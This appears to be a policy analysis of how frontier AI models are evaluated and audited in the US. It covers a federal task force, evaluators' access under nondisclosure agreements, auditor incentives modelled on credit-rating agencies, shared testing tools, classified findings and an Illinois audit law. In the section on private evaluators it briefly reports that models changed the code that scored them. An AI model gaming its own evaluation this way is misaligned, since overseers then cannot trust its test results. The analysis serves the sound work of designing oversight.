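In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

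In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicted that Clayton would give the six companies an implicit "green light" to form a self-regulatory organization. The task force would offer voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needed legal powers over the organization. Nguyen wanted the organization to include companies that use AI in finance and health care, government laboratories and public interest groups. These members could publicly object, or appeal to a government overseer, if the AI companies ignored their advice.

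He also suggested that a national laboratory or a federally funded research center connect the organization with the national security agencies. The Center already does much of this through its TRAINS taskforce, so his plan would give another institution one of the Center's more useful jobs.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, would run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, would build a system for companies to report incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. None of the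 assignments Stan describes went to the Center. By early December, neither the companies nor the White House seems to have announced that a self-regulatory organization had opened.

### What private evaluators can do now

Private evaluators already do good technical work. For example, METR caught models changing the code that scored them, and Scale built a chemistry benchmark with the Center. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale.

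Access is a bigger limitation than skill. According to Nguyen and colleagues, each company decides for each release whether to give an evaluator access, and it requires a nondisclosure agreement. An evaluator that finds something embarrassing may not be able to publish it and may not get access to the next model. Evaluators may also have no access to models that a developer uses only internally. The Center depends on voluntary cooperation too, but it has standing agreements.

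A legal duty of access, as in the Great American AI Act, would be the most reliable solution if someone defined "sufficient access". As Apollo Research told NIST, testers may need a version of the model without safeguards, and "company materials" might not cover that. The next best option is a multiyear contract, which would protect an evaluator from losing access after one bad report, though the company could still decline to renew.

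### When the tested company pays

Nguyen and colleagues compare paid AI evaluators to credit-rating agencies. When a company sells bonds, it usually pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. A seller that expects a poor rating from one agency can try another, so agencies have a reason to rate generously. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many securities based on risky mortgages, and were paid by the banks selling those securities.

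AI auditors could be harder to keep honest than rating agencies. Bonds default often enough for investors to find out which agencies rate badly. AI catastrophes will probably be much rarer, so a lenient auditor could keep a clean record for years.

The Great American AI Act relies on the threat of losing a license. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients of equal value and discovers a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client with probability *p*. If it hides the problem, the Center finds out and revokes its license with probability *q*, and the auditor loses all *n* clients. Reporting the problem is better for business when:

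*q* × *n* > *p*

If *p* is 50%, an auditor with five clients does better by being honest if *q*, its chance of getting caught, is above 10%. For an auditor with one client, the threshold is 50%. If the Center rechecked one audit in five and detected a hidden problem half the time, *q* would be 10%. The auditor with five clients would then have little to gain either way, while the auditor with one client would still have a strong reason to stay quiet.

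The model is crude, because auditors also care about their reputations and many would be honest anyway. But there are so few developers that competition among several auditors would leave most of them with one or two clients, and the threat is weakest for auditors with so few. The model also implies that the Center could not give up testing altogether if it became a licensing agency, because its staff would need the skill and access to repeat parts of an audit to catch a bad one.

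Assigning auditors at random would bring *p* close to zero, since a client could not punish an auditor by choosing another. But it would not stop an auditor's employees from being lenient with a company they hoped to work for later. This is partly why Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators.

FINRA addresses conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues are not fully convinced that this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts over time. They prefer that industry not fund the writing of specifications, so that an evaluator under pressure would at least have to apply a definition of failure that someone else wrote.

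The Great American AI Act would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Without that protection, few firms might enter the business, because one disaster could bankrupt an auditor. But the protection would give auditors one less reason to be careful. Congress could limit it to auditors that had followed a methodology published by NIST or the Center, which would also give companies a strong reason to follow the government's methods.

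### Whether competing methods catch more dangers

Several private evaluators might notice dangers that one government team would miss. If two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Evaluators with different methods can check each other's results only if they test the same model. If each developer hires one auditor, as the Great American AI Act would allow, the country would have more testing capacity, but only one firm would judge each model. Having a second evaluator test the most dangerous subjects would provide that check and cost less than duplicating the whole audit.

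Shared tools reduce the benefit of using two evaluators somewhat. Suppose each evaluator misses the ability 30% of the time, and a fault in the shared software causes half of those misses. The fault then hides the ability from both evaluators 15% of the time. When the software works, each evaluator has about an 18% chance of missing the ability (0.15 / 0.85). Overall, both miss it about 18% of the time (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.18²), twice as often as if their mistakes were unrelated. Shared tools are still worth having because they make results comparable, but evaluators should also run some tests with their own tools.

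### Findings that may be state secrets

An AI evaluation could easily produce a national security secret, such as a new way to attack a power grid or make a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has ever done so. An organization with early access to every leading model would also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

Under the proposal, a small group of intelligence staff would use secret information about threats to improve the tests but would not write them. The public would get ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and officials would get classified details. The proposal calls for these rules to be in place before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

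The plan is sensible, but it weakens one of the main advantages of private testing, that officials cannot easily stop a private evaluator from publishing. If the evaluator used classified information to design a test, the government could restrict what the evaluator published about the result. Requiring security clearances would also make it harder to hire foreign researchers. For the most sensitive tests, a private evaluator might be almost as dependent on the government as the Center is.

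### Illinois needs auditors by 2028

In July, Illinois adopted a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first such law. The audits start in 2028, which leaves auditors little more than a year to prepare.

Auditors will need staff who can judge whether a developer's tests are any good, and access to the developer's records and probably its models. Accountants can check whether a company followed its written procedures, but they may not notice that a hacking score is too low because the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. If nobody sets a common standard for auditors, developers will have a reason to choose the least demanding one.

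SAFA plans to certify auditors, but this would let a body founded by the companies that need audits decide who is qualified to perform them. NIST could offer an alternative fairly quickly through its accreditation program, which already checks the private laboratories that test encryption products. NIST would first need a written account of what a competent AI audit includes, and its guidance on benchmarks and uplift covers only part of that. Congress could make the effort unnecessary by passing the Great American AI Act, which would probably override the Illinois audits for three years and replace them with its own.
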